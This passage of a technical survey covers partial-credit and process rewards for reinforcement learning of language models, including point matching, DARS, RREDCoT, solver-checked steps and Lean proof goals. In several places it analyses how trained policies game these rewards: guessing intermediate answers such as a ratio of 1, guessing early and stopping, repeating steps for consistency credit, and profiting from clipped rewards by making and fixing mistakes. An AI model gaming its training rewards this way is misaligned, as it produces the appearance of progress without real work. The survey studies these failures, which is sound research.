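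Ng and colleagues also proved that any other bonus for moving between states can make a worse policy look best, unless one assumes more about the task. The circling bicycle is an example. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that individual moves around a circle can still earn positive bonuses under a potential. But with γ = 1, the agent loses them again on the way back, so the bonuses for a full circle sum to zero.

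Requiring the potential to be 0 at final states cancels the partial credit in a failed rollout's total. If the potential is the number of completed steps, rollout D, which goes wrong only in its last step, earns 1 and 1 and then loses 2 when it stops. Its total is 0, the same as for rollout A, which gets nothing right. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) makes the general point that if only the goal earns a reward and final potentials are 0, all finite attempts that miss the goal have the same return. GRPO on rollout totals would still learn nothing from four failures. Crediting each step with all the rewards that follow it wouldn't help on average either, because that sum is the final result minus the current potential, which gives the same average update as the final result alone.

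Partial credit for failed rollouts therefore requires giving up this guarantee and finding a weaker one.

### How progressive point matching works

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a method that, under one assumption, gives failed attempts partial credit without changing which policy is best. The policy sees only the original problem, whereas SCRL changes the prompt. The method uses the reference solution only to compute rewards.

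1. A language model turns the reference solution into a list of reasoning points. A reasoning point is a result that later work can use without repeating its derivation, such as a proved lemma. The last point is the final answer.
2. A language model arranges the points in a graph, with an arrow from u to v if v depends on u.
3. The policy writes a rollout, and the training code cuts it into segments. In tasks with several turns, each turn is a segment. Otherwise the code divides the token limit into four equal parts, so a short rollout may leave the last ones empty.
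4. After each segment, another language model, the judge, reads the rollout up to that point and marks which reasoning points it contains.
5. The code also counts points that later progress has made obsolete. A point counts as reached once every point that depends on it has been reached. Fu and colleagues call this shortcutting.
6. The segment's reward is the increase in φ, the number of points reached.

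On the 360 problem, the graph is a chain from the factorisation to the counts to the answer. Rollout A ends with φ = 0, B and C with 1, and D with 2, so the four failures no longer all score the same. A rollout that counts the divisors of 60 stays at 0 until it reaches the answer, 12. Then φ jumps to 3, because the answer makes the counts obsolete and the counts make the factorisation obsolete. Withholding credit for the factorisation would reward the policy for writing down unnecessary results.

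The judge is instructed to mark a point if the rollout states the correct result, whether or not the argument for it is sound. A guessed or memorised intermediate result therefore gets as much credit as a derived one.

To choose these instructions, Fu and colleagues gave the policy longer and longer openings of reference solutions and measured how often it could finish the solution. A good judge's scores should rise with this solve rate. The rank correlation between the two was 0.856 with the chosen instructions and 0.768 with an ordinary grading prompt.

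### What the theorem guarantees

Fu and colleagues prove that if some policy reaches the final answer with probability 1, the policies that maximize expected total segment reward are exactly those that maximize expected outcome reward.

The proof uses another telescoping sum. A rollout starts with no points, so its segment rewards add up to the final value of φ, which is at most n, the number of points. Shortcutting ensures that φ = n whenever the rollout reaches the answer, by any route. Since the answer is one of the points, a rollout that doesn't reach it gets less than n. A policy can therefore average n only by always reaching the answer. Without shortcutting, a correct solution that skipped some points would get less than n, and the proof would fail.

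These rewards match potential-based shaping before the last step, but a failed rollout keeps its final potential, so D ends with 2 instead of 0.

The guarantee covers only the best policies, not the ranking of the others. With shortcutting, the policy that follows the reference still averages 0.3·3 + 0.7·2 = 2.3 on the 360 problem, while the one that counts the divisors of 60 averages 0.9·3 = 2.7, which corrects the ranking. But if the second policy's solve rate were 70%, it would average 2.1, less than the first policy, which solves the problem 30% of the time. If no available policy always succeeds, a worse solver can receive the highest reward.

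This can happen in practice when the token limit is too short for complete solutions. Fu and colleagues distinguish three cases. With a very short limit, a policy can at best make partial progress. A medium limit pushes it towards guessing an answer before it runs out of tokens. The theorem describes what training should favour only when the limit is long. They place their synthetic tasks in this last case but their experiments on real mathematics problems in the first two, where the theorem's assumption is doubtful.

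### Less noise on long problems

A second theorem concerns the signal-to-noise ratio of policy updates, which is the size of the average update divided by the standard deviation of the update. Suppose a problem has n points, and the policy reaches each one with probability p once it has all the prerequisites. With outcome rewards, the ratio shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2). The number of rollouts needed for a reliable update grows with the inverse square of the ratio, so at p = 0.8, going from 8 points to 24 requires about 36 times as many rollouts.

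Under some conditions on the graph, scoring each rollout by its share of points makes the ratio shrink only as 1/√n. With a separate reward for each turn, the ratio stays constant if the points form a chain and grows as √n if they are independent. But in this analysis, each turn is rewarded only for its own point, so an early result gets no credit for making later ones possible, as in SCRL. The average update therefore differs from that of the version with one score per rollout.

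### Results on synthetic and real problems

Results on the synthetic tasks match the theory. The advantage over outcome rewards grew with the number of subproblems on both a series of independent arithmetic puzzles and a chain of matrix operations, but more slowly on the chain.

Fu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B on GSM-Infinite, which generates word problems of adjustable length. They compared their method with GRPO and several alternatives. Verifree rewards reasoning that makes the reference solution more probable. Self-distillation trains the policy to imitate the predictions it makes when it is given the reference solution. In the process-reward baseline, a language model checks whether each segment is logically correct. The table shows solve rates in percent after equal amounts of training text.

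| Method | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| GRPO with outcome rewards | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Verifree | 82.8 | 12.6 | 9.8 |
| Self-distillation | 28.3 | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| Process rewards | 32.9 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Point matching, one score per rollout | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
| Point matching, one score per segment | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

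Segment rewards did slightly worse than outcome rewards on the shortest problems but far better on the longer ones. The 19.1% depends on adding the outcome reward to every segment's reward. With point matching alone, the model reached only 6.3%, barely better than no training, so partial credit did not replace the outcome reward here.

To test the method on real mathematics, the team trained Qwen3-4B on problems from the Polaris collection, with a limit of 8,192 tokens in training and 16,384 in testing. Point matching reached 25.8% accuracy on the training problems, compared with 20.3% for GRPO, but showed little sign of an advantage on new problems. It led GRPO by 1.8 percentage points on held-out problems and 2.5 on the HMMT 2025 competition, but trailed it by 2.5 on AIME 2025.

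The clearest gains came on POPE-hard, a set of 382 problems that the base model failed in all 16 attempts but could sometimes solve after reading ten paragraphs of the reference solution. POPE, the strongest earlier method tested, adds the opening of the reference solution to half of the prompts. The table shows percent accuracy on POPE-hard for models trained with a 4,096-token limit and tested with a 16,384-token limit.

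| Method | One attempt | Any of 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| GRPO | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| Process rewards | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| POPE | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| Point matching, reference order required | 0.04 | 3.2 |
| Point matching without shortcutting | 2.1 | 9.3 |
| Point matching | 3.5 | 14.8 |

About 95% of rollouts provided a learning signal under point matching, compared with 0.2% under outcome rewards. The model still failed most of the problems, and its scores on POPE-hard are weak evidence of how it would do on unfamiliar problems. With a training limit of 8,192 tokens, shortcutting made almost no difference to single-attempt accuracy, which was 3.9% with it and 4.1% without.

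The longer limit also did not clearly help, because the policy learned to guess early and stop. At 4,096 tokens, the policy never reached a correct answer in training, so guessing earned no reward and all the reward came from intermediate points.

### Dependency-aware reward shaping

In point matching, progress can never fall, so a policy that finds a correct result and later replaces it with a wrong one keeps the credit. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced dependency-aware reward shaping (DARS), which takes credit away as well as giving it.

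DARS represents a task as a graph of conditions, such as "the agent is holding the right object", with arrows from prerequisites to what depends on them. A language model, the annotator, reads each finished rollout once and reports which conditions each step verifies, invalidates or repairs. It assigns no scores. A fixed formula turns the reports into a potential:

Φ(t) = (1/M) · Σ S_i(t) · w_i(t)

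M is the number of conditions. S_i is 1 if condition i is currently verified and 0 otherwise. The weight w_i is 1 if none of condition i's prerequisites is broken, and e^(−λd) if the nearest broken one is d arrows away. A step's reward is the change in Φ, clipped to [−κ, κ] and multiplied by a constant.

Suppose a rollout on the 360 problem has found the factorisation and the counts, so Φ = 2/3. It then wrongly changes the factorisation to 2²·3²·5. With λ = 1, the factorisation loses all its credit and the counts keep 37% of theirs, so Φ falls to 0.12. If a later step restores the factorisation, Φ returns to 2/3 without the policy having to redo the counts.

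The limit κ again lets a policy gain reward by making and fixing a mistake, as in the circling bicycle example, though on a smaller scale. Most of the experiments used κ = 0.3, so the fall of 0.54 is penalised by only 0.3. If the policy withdraws the mistake in one step and re-establishes the factorisation in the next, it receives 0.21 and then 0.30, for a net gain of 0.21. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the limit can prevent the rewards from cancelling, and they do not claim that their reward preserves the best policy. In one household environment, only about 5% of the annotated rollouts contained a repair that did not re-establish the condition at once. Even without the limit, a failed rollout would keep its final potential, as in point matching.

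DARS worked best on tasks with many turns. In ALFWorld, the household environment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a 96.9% success rate with DARS and 86.9% with GiGPO, a relative of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same state. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain was only half a percentage point because GiGPO already reached 98.1%. These numbers come from single training runs.

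The gains in mathematics were small. Without tools, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 57.5% before training and 58.2% with DARS, and Qwen3-4B went from 79.2% to 79.5%. Training with a single score for the whole rollout, based on the same annotations, produced 56.9% and 79.1%. Few steps in these solutions received negative credit, so the experiment hardly tested how DARS handles mistakes and repairs.

In a separate ALFWorld test, success fell from 92.0% to 86.0% when a broken prerequisite no longer reduced the credit for dependent work. In another set of runs, success was 84.2% when a broken prerequisite removed all credit for dependent work, compared with 94.3% when it reduced that credit moderately.

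The annotator is a weak point. Reviewers checked 54 of its ALFWorld reports, chosen to include difficult cases, and found 63% correct, 22% with a minor error and 15% with a major one.

### RREDCoT: dividing up the final reward

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *RREDCoT*, use the reference solution without adding any reward. Their method, from June 2026, divides the existing reward of a rollout among its segments. After each segment, the policy reads the text so far and computes two probabilities: that of giving the reference answer immediately, and that of writing the reference solution next. The second stands in for the chance that further reasoning will succeed. A segment's raw credit is the change in both:

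credit_k = change in P(reference answer) + change in P(reference solution)

If the raw credits are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, the segments get 37.5%, 12.5% and 50% of the rollout's advantage. The model only evaluates existing text, so it doesn't need to sample completions, but training still took 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as GRPO.

The theoretical condition is that the shares add up to 1, so that the rollout's total reward stays the same. In their main experiment, Ielanskyi and colleagues instead scaled the credits so that their absolute values added up to 1. That meets the condition only if no credit is negative. For example, shares of 0.4, −0.2 and 0.4 add up to 0.6.

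With rewards of 0 and 1, RREDCoT has no reward to divide when every rollout fails, so it is for problems that the policy sometimes solves. After 500 updates of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it beat GRPO on four of five mathematics tests by 1.9 to 5.8 points and lost by 1.7 points on AIME 2025. The comparison may not isolate the effect of dividing rewards, because GRPO used ordinary answer checks, whereas Ielanskyi and colleagues chose RREDCoT's scaling to fit rewards based on the probability of the reference answer.

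### Correct solutions by another route

The table compares the total credit for three rollouts on the 360 problem, assuming that point matching uses the full chain of obsolete points and the DARS annotator uses the reference's three steps.

| Rollout | Sum of milestones | Outcome with potential-based shaping | Point matching | DARS potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, wrong answer | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
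| Reference route, correct | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Divisors of 60, correct | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |

Fu and colleagues address this problem with shortcutting, and the POPE-hard results support it. Requiring the reference order almost eliminated the gain, perhaps because the policy could not reach some of the reference points. But a language model writes the graph that shortcutting depends on, and for real mathematics problems it is instructed not to let a final answer make specific derivations obsolete. In the accompanying worked example, the final answer covers eight of the nine other points through a chain of rules, but not the first. A correct solution by another route could therefore miss full credit, which the proof assumes cannot happen. Even with a perfect graph, such a solution would receive all its point-matching reward in the segment that states the answer and none in the earlier segments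 that made the answer possible.

Chen and colleagues address this issue in the annotator's instructions. For mathematics without tools, the annotator should list the minimum steps the problem needs, based on the problem and the reference rather than on how the policy organised its work. This helps if the policy merges or reorders steps. It does not guarantee credit for a different method, because DARS has no shortcutting, so verifying an answer does not verify its prerequisites. A separate outcome reward can make up for this, but they also describe a version in which the advantage of the whole rollout comes from the final potential. In that version, rollout D could rank above the correct solution.

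The problem is smaller when the graph describes the result instead of the method. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the graph's conditions include the right product type, size and price. Every successful purchase must satisfy these conditions, but the agent can check them in any order. Replacing this graph with a chain that follows the order of the rollout's steps reduced success from 63.2% to 49.0%.

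For RREDCoT, an unfamiliar route mainly affects how the reward is divided. A rollout that reaches 12 through the divisors of 60 still gets its outcome reward. But writing "60 = 2²·3·5" may make the reference solution less probable. That segment could then receive a negative share, and training would make it less likely even though the rollout succeeded. Ielanskyi and colleagues show that their estimate leaves out all successful solutions that are not in the reference set, and they concede that the credits could be "nonsensical" when a problem has several very different solutions. As one remedy, they suggest including several reference solutions, among them correct ones from the policy itself. Otherwise they assume that such problems are rare, partly because, they say, mathematics datasets have unique solutions. These datasets usually have unique answers, but there can be more than one way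 to reach an answer, and the 360 problem has at least two.

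## Geometry, code and search: subproblems checked by a program

Point matching and DARS both need a language model to judge how far a rollout has got. In some tasks, a program can judge this instead by comparing numbers, running code or searching for the best way to continue. An exact check avoids the language model's mistakes, but it doesn't determine how much credit a correct step should get for its effect on later steps, or whether the subproblem was worth posing.

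### Geometry: turning proofs into numbers

In SCRL, a language model writes the milestone questions, and some of the stored answers are wrong. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Milestones over Outcome*, avoid this by starting from formal proofs. Their data generator, TrustGeoGen, creates plane geometry problems with proofs, and a built-in verifier checks that every statement in a proof can be derived. Chen and colleagues split each proof into single statements and turn each into a question with a numerical answer. For example, the statement that segments AB and CD are equally long becomes a question about the ratio |AB|/|CD|, and the answer is 1. The last question is the original problem.

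The policy answers all the questions in one rollout, and GRPO trains it on the share it gets right:

R = correct answers / number of questions

The reward has no prefix rule, so a correct answer counts even if all the earlier ones are wrong. The original problem gets no extra weight. With ten questions, a rollout that misses only the original problem gets a reward of 0.9, while one that solves only the original problem gets 0.1. This reward can therefore favour the worse solver, as the simple sum of milestones can on the 360 problem.

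Chen and colleagues trained two models that can read diagrams, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 256 problems. On 256 new problems of the same kind, the larger model answered 50.2% of the questions correctly before training and 87.7% afterwards. The share of problems on which it answered every question correctly rose from 2.3% to 15.2%.

They report an average gain of 9.7 points in geometry for this model, but that average includes three measures of how well the model answers the intermediate questions. On the six other geometry tests, which score only final answers, the gain is 4.1 points. The next table shows average accuracy in percent without those three measures. It compares the reward with two alternatives, one based on the final answer alone and one that requires every answer to be correct.

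| Tests | Before training | Final answer | All answers correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry (6 tests) | 45.5 | 43.4 | 42.1 | 49.6 |
| General mathematics (2) | 42.9 | 46.3 | 49.7 | 50.9 |
| General reasoning (2) | 21.5 | 21.6 | 25.8 | 24.3 |

Rewarding the share of correct answers worked best in two of the three groups, and in all three for the smaller model. Part of its lead over the final-answer reward in geometry comes from one test, on which the final-answer reward lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 42.6%. Without that test, the lead shrinks from 6.2 points to 4.1. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues hid some of the intermediate questions during training. Average accuracy on five tests fell from 37.0% with all the questions to 33.5% with only the final one.

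The conversion to numbers also makes some answers easy to guess. Every statement that two segments are equal becomes a ratio of 1, so a policy can learn to answer 1 without deriving anything. On the new problems, the larger model's share of correct answers rose by 37.5 points. Its reasoning score, graded by a language model, rose by only 8 points, from 15.7 to 23.7. The two scales are not directly comparable, but the difference suggests many of the additional correct answers came without a sound derivation.

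### Scientific code: a reward for each function

In programming, a step can be a function, and the check can be a set of tests. *SciWalker* (2026) builds training problems of this kind from scientific software libraries. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes each problem along with tests and two independent solutions. A program runs both solutions on the same inputs and sends any errors back to the model to fix. Of 66,889 candidate outlines, 8,178 became finished problems, together containing 37,820 substeps.

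One problem asks for the curve y(t) = A·exp(−kt) + B that best fits measurements of a chemical reaction. In the first substep, the policy writes a function that computes the errors of a given curve and their derivatives. In the second, it uses these to improve A, k and B once. In the third, it repeats this until the fit is good enough.

For each problem, the policy writes eight complete solutions, one substep at a time, with its own earlier code in the prompt. A substep earns 1 if its code passes all the tests for that substep and 0 otherwise. As in SCRL, training compares this reward only with the rewards for the same substep in the other solutions, and does not count rewards for later substeps.

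Suppose all eight solutions pass the tests for substep 1, but four of them do so with very slow code. Substep 3 calls this code many times, so these four exceed the time limit there, while the other four pass. On substep 1 all the rewards are equal, so every advantage is 0 and training doesn't discourage the slow code. If the slow code passed the substep 1 tests slightly more often, training would favour it. On substep 3, the four solutions with fast code get an advantage of +0.94 and the four with slow code get −0.94, although their code for substep 3 may be identical.

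The misplaced blame on substep 3 mostly adds noise. If every possible continuation of the slow code fails, they all get the same negative advantage, and the effects cancel on average. But more samples won't correct the missing blame on substep 1, because no reward for that substep depends on speed.

Passing later rewards back would fix this, but later failures could then cancel the credit for correct early work, as they did for rollouts B and C on the 360 problem. Purely local rewards do less harm when the tests cover everything that later substeps need. SciWalker's tests include varied parameters and boundary cases. A speed test for substep 1 would catch the slow code in this example.

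After 150 updates, a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters solved 39.2% of the subproblems in SciCode, a benchmark of research programming, up from 29.3% before training. Its average over 16 benchmarks rose from 72.6% to 82.0%. But *SciWalker* includes no run that rewards only the finished program, so these gains don't show how much the substep rewards contributed. Some of the improvement may come from correcting faults that an outcome reward could also correct. For example, in one attempt at a SciCode task before this training, the model's output went back and forth over whether to import a library until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

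### Optimization: the best value still reachable

A local reward is less short-sighted if the check accounts for later steps. In *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces*, Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar (2026) study tasks with many valid solutions, some better than others, such as packing a knapsack or assigning people to roles.

In the basic setup, a program tracks the partial solution and turns it into a prompt with the task, the constraints and the relevant history. The policy replies with its reasoning and an action, such as "add item B". The program extracts the action, checks that the constraints allow it, updates the partial solution and writes the next prompt. Choosing the next action at each intermediate state thus becomes a separate subproblem.

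To score the choice, a solver computes the best final value that is still possible:

V*(s) = the highest value of any complete solution reachable from state s

The reward for moving from s to s′ is V*(s′) − V*(s).

Suppose a knapsack holds 10 kg and there are three items to choose from. Item A weighs 6 kg and is worth 10, B weighs 5 kg and is worth 7, and C weighs 5 kg and is worth 6. The best solution is B and C, worth 13. If the policy starts with A, the most valuable item, nothing else fits and the best possible value drops to 10. The reward for starting with A is 10 − 13 = −3, while starting with B or C earns 0.

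With exact values, this reward measures how much a step worsens the best solution still reachable. It is never positive, because an action can rule out good solutions but can't create new ones. A policy that earns 0 at every step ends with an optimal solution, so scoring each step only for its own effect is enough here. SciWalker's tests don't provide this guarantee, because they don't measure how a function affects the rest of the program.

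However, V* assumes perfect choices from then on, so unlike VinePPO's solve rates, it can lead a policy into states from which only a perfect solver could succeed.

Astorga and colleagues also tested a version that uses only the ranking of the actions. Each of the G sampled replies competes with every other, and its advantage is

A = (wins − losses) / (G − 1)

Suppose four replies contain the actions B, C, A and one that the constraints forbid. B and C tie and beat the other two, so each gets an advantage of 2/3. A gets −1/3 and the forbidden action gets −1. The advantages no longer depend on how much value an action gives up, so one very bad action can't dominate the update.

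Computing V* after every action can take too long on large problems. In that case, Astorga and colleagues use complete solutions instead of rewarding individual transitions. The model searches for solutions from the start, a program scores the ones it finds, and they train the model to imitate every step of the best one. This also reinforces any poor steps in that solution.

To be more efficient, the search drops forbidden actions immediately and merges replies that word the same action differently. Without any training, these two rules raised the share of valid solutions in a tree search from 19.8% to 72.8% and the share of optimal ones from 4.8% to 10.9%. On knapsack problems, a model trained on the best solutions from such a search performed nearly as well as one trained with a solver's help.

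In the comparison with outcome rewards, a 3-billion-parameter model had to build four-action solutions by itself. The table shows the results on 256 new problems per task as percentages.

| Task and training signal | Optimal | Near-optimal, one attempt | Near-optimal, any of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, outcome only | 2.0 | 7.5 | 34.8 |
| Knapsack, change in V* | 5.6 | 14.5 | 49.6 |
| Knapsack, ranking | 10.5 | 19.2 | 50.0 |
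| Role assignment, outcome only | 9.0 | 10.4 | 44.9 |
| Role assignment, change in V* | 7.6 | 8.8 | 43.8 |
| Role assignment, ranking | 9.3 | 10.5 | 36.7 |

The solver's rewards helped a lot on knapsack problems but hardly at all on role assignment, where ranking reduced the share of problems solved within eight attempts. One possible reason is that outcome rewards already worked better on role assignment, raising the share of valid solutions from 11% to 76%, compared with 12% to 24% on knapsack problems. All the runs had the same number of updates, but Astorga and colleagues did not match the computation used, which includes the solver's work for two of the three signals.

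Even with a solver, the training problems must not be too hard, because the solver can only reward good actions that the policy proposes. On puzzles about covering a shape with pieces, training a 7-billion-parameter model only on the hardest of four levels did not improve its results on any level. Training on all four in order of difficulty raised its success rate within eight attempts on the second-hardest level from 5.3% to 22.5%.

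### Puzzles: scoring moves against a solver's choice

*Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler reward. A move earns +1 if it is among the solver's preferred moves and −1 if it is illegal or unreadable. Most other moves earn 0.

Each of the three games has its own solver. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, a search finds the shortest solutions, and any move that starts one of them earns +1. In Sudoku, the solver has the solution and gives priority to cells where only one digit fits. A wrong digit earns −1. In Minesweeper, the solver computes the probability of a mine in each hidden cell from all the arrangements of mines that fit the visible numbers. It gives priority to moves that are certain to be right, such as opening a safe cell. If there are none, it selects the guess with the lowest risk.

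At every state, the policy proposes four moves. Training compares their rewards, and the game continues with one of the best moves. Rewards from later moves don't count toward the current one, so only the solver accounts for what happens later in the game. The table shows the percentage of games solved by a 4-billion-parameter model. The results of training with these rewards are under "solver's moves".

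| Training | Sokoban | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| GRPO | 12.2 | 29.0 | 4.2 |
| VinePPO | 6.8 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Solver's moves | 28.4 | 80.6 | 32.6 |
| The solver itself | 100 | 100 | 78.6 |

VinePPO probably failed on Sudoku because its completions almost never succeeded. The slowest solver, for Sokoban, took only about a tenth of a second per step, but Yuan and colleagues did not match total computation across methods. They also did not compare their method with direct imitation of the solver's moves, an obvious alternative when a solver is available.

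The three-level score is coarser than a change in V*. In Sokoban, pushing a box into a corner, which can make the puzzle unsolvable, earns the same 0 as a step in the wrong direction, which only wastes time.

The benefits extended slightly beyond the games. When Yuan and colleagues trained on mathematics alone, the average over seven general tests was 49.3%. Adding the three games raised it to 51.3% with outcome rewards for the games and 52.8% with solver rewards.

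Randomly swapping the rewards of +1 and 0 in Sokoban tests how much the checker's quality matters. Success fell from 28.4% to 14.6% with 20% of the rewards swapped, and to 16.8% with 40% swapped. The higher score at 40% is probably due to chance, because each number comes from one trained model.

They also prove a bound for a simplified case, in which the checker gives only 0 or 1 and its errors do not affect which states the policy visits. If the checker is wrong on a share ε of the policy's moves, the average update differs from the correct one by at most

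G · ε

where G here is the largest possible length of ∇log π.

Random errors are a mild test of this dependence. With 40% of the labels swapped, a preferred move still receives 0.6 on average and another legal move 0.4, so more data could partly make up for the noise. More data would not help if the checker always rejected one kind of good move, because the checker would misrank those moves every time.

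Many tasks have no such solver. Zhang points out that the value of a web search, for instance, depends on results nobody knows in advance. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) notes that solver-based rewards have so far come from task-specific checkers in controlled environments, and proposes a common formal language for checking more open-ended tasks.

Yuan and colleagues also replaced the solver with a stronger language model on simulated customer-service tasks. This model could see hidden information, including a reference solution, and the policy earned +1 for matching one of its three suggested actions. The trained policy solved 46.4% of held-out airline tasks, compared with 34.8% for GRPO, and 55.3% of retail tasks, compared with 43.4%. These tests had only 23 airline tasks and 53 retail tasks. In telecommunications, which was not used in training, the policy solved 22.5% of tasks, barely more than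 the 20.2% it solved before training. The reward is no longer an exact check, since it depends on which actions the stronger model suggests.

### Choosing subgoals that the solver can use

An intermediate result can pass a program's check and still not help the policy that has to continue from it. For a policy that is good at counting the divisors of 60, the reference solution's step of finding the exponents in the prime factorization of 360 may be a poor subgoal. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) studies this mismatch with two separate models. One proposes an intermediate result, and the other, the synthesizer, writes a short piece of code to produce it.

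In one example, a program has to turn the list [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4]. The reference program subtracts 2 from every number, keeps the positive results and doubles them, so its first intermediate result is [7, −1, 2, −2, −1]. A model trained to imitate reference results proposed [7, 0, 2, 3, −1] instead. Three of the five numbers match, so the error is small under an ordinary imitation loss. But no single operation in the programming language can produce this list from the input. For instance, applying the same operation to every number can't turn the first 1 into 0 and the second into −1.

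Zenkner and colleagues therefore add a reward based on the synthesizer. For a proposed subgoal O,

R(O) = −CE(synthesizer's prediction given O, next step of the reference program)

CE is the cross-entropy, which is low when the synthesizer gives the correct code a high probability. The advantage of a sampled subgoal is its reward minus the reward of the subgoal the proposing model would choose by default. Unlike the other rewards in these experiments, this one depends on a trained network's probabilities. A program later does the exact check by running the finished code on the examples.

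On DeepCoder, a set of list-processing tasks, the model trained this way proposed the exact reference subgoal in only 31.7% of steps, compared with 79.2% for pure imitation. But the synthesizer wrote the correct code in 87.2% of steps, up from 73.0% with pure imitation. Success rose from 66.5% to 73.6% on complete tasks and from 33.3% to 40.7% on programs longer than those in training.

A control experiment supports the explanation that the gain comes from choosing among possible subgoals. In RobustFill, a set of text-editing tasks, the required output fixes the order of the steps, and both methods scored 94.1%.

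Reference subgoals still work better overall. The synthesizer solved 94.7% of the DeepCoder tasks when given them directly. But out of 2,000 tasks, Zenkner and colleagues found an average of 63 that only the solver-aware method solved, almost always with a program different from the reference. In one case, the synthesizer failed when given every correct intermediate result from the five-step reference program, while the solver-aware method found a four-step program.

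When trained on the synthesizer's reward without the imitation loss, the proposing model drifted to meaningless subgoals that the synthesizer could still handle on the training data, and success on new tasks fell below 20%. The method also scores each subgoal only for its own step, and the proposing model must be retrained for each new synthesizer. In a small test, an 8-billion-parameter language model solved 69 of 200 tasks after training with the solver's reward and 61 after the same amount of additional imitation, which is consistent with the main results.

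### Logic puzzles: rewarding new deductions

A logic solver can confirm a trivial restatement as easily as a real advance, so ease of confirmation is a poor measure of a step's value. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the solver to reward steps that add something to the earlier ones.

The policy writes each step both in words and as a formula that the solver, Z3, can read. Their definitions separate the puzzle's general rules, such as "each person lives in exactly one house", from its clues. A step is

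- valid if the rules and clues together imply it,
- new if it is valid, does not restate a clue, and does not follow from the rules and earlier steps alone,
- contradictory if it cannot be true together with the rules, clues and earlier steps.

In one of the puzzles, Alice, Bob and Carol live in three houses in a row. The clues say that the person in house 2 drinks tea, that Bob lives where tea is served, and that Alice lives immediately to the left of the cat owner. "Bob lives in house 2" is a new step, but after that "Bob does not live in house 1" adds nothing, because it follows from the first step and the rules.

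The order of the steps affects which ones count. After "Bob lives in house 2", the policy can write "Alice does not live in house 3", which is new because it needs the clue about the cat. "Alice lives in house 1" is then no longer new, although it is probably more useful. If the policy writes "Alice lives in house 1" first, that step counts as new and the one about house 3 does not.

The step checks go into one reward for the whole rollout. If the policy's translation of the clues passes a consistency check, the reward is

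R = 0.15·parsed + 0.10·format + 0.60·correct + (0.5 + 0.5·correct) · (0.40·new + 0.30·consistent − 0.15·contradictory)

The first two terms reward output that a program can read, and "consistent" means the steps fit the final answer. If each part lies between 0 and 1 and "correct" is either 0 or 1, a wrong answer earns at most 0.60 and a correct one at least 0.60, so partial credit can't give a failed rollout a higher reward than a successful one.

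The table shows the percentage of ZebraLogic puzzles solved, with the better of two outcome-only runs for each model.

| Model | Outcome only | Without reward for new steps | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.6 | 19.3 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 67.3 | 61.4 | 73.7 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 49.0 | 53.7 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.9 | 69.4 | 77.9 |

Training with the full reward also beat outcome-only training by 5 to 11 points on law-school admission puzzles and by 8 to 16 points on puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. Without the reward for new steps, three of the four models did worse on ZebraLogic than with outcome rewards alone. The remaining step rewards depend only on consistency and the absence of contradictions, so a policy can also get them by repeating itself. For the 4B model, correct solutions averaged 35 steps without the reward for new steps and 22 with it.

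However, Z3 checks deductions against the policy's own translation of the clues, not the original puzzle. Ali and colleagues give step rewards only if that translation leads to exactly one answer. A wrong translation can still pass this test, and Z3 then accepts deductions that are false in the original puzzle. On the largest puzzles, 64% of the 4B model's outputs gave the solver a set of constraints without contradictions, but only 20% solved the puzzle.

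## DeepSeek-Prover-V2: proofs in which each step leaves explicit goals

In the logic-puzzle experiments, the solver checked deductions against the policy's own translation of the clues. A proof assistant instead starts from a formal statement and, after every step, lists the goals that remain to be proved. These goals are the subproblems, so nobody has to write questions or supply answers.

### How a proof assistant keeps track of goals

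In Lean, the user states a theorem and then writes commands called tactics to prove it. At each point, Lean shows the proof state, which lists the remaining goals and the facts available for proving them. A tactic either closes a goal or replaces it with others, and Lean reports an error if the tactic cannot be applied. The theorem is proved once no goals remain and Lean's core program, the kernel, has accepted the complete proof.

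Suppose we know that n is a multiple of 6 and want to prove that n is a multiple of 2 and a multiple of 3. This goal has the form "A and B".

| Tactic | Effect | Goals still open |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | – | n is a multiple of 2 and a multiple of 3 |
| `constructor` | Splits "A and B" into A and B | n is a multiple of 2; n is a multiple of 3 |
| `omega` | Proves the first goal by whole-number arithmetic | n is a multiple of 3 |
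| `omega` | Proves the second goal in the same way | none |

After the first tactic, the proof state contains two complete subproblems. Each includes the fact that n is a multiple of 6, so two provers could work on them separately.

Lean can accept a tactic even if the new goals it creates are false. Suppose the theorem were that n is a multiple of 4 *or* a multiple of 3. The policy could choose to prove the first half, and Lean would accept the tactic, leaving the goal "n is a multiple of 4", which is false for n = 6.

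### HyperTree Proof Search: multiplying the chances

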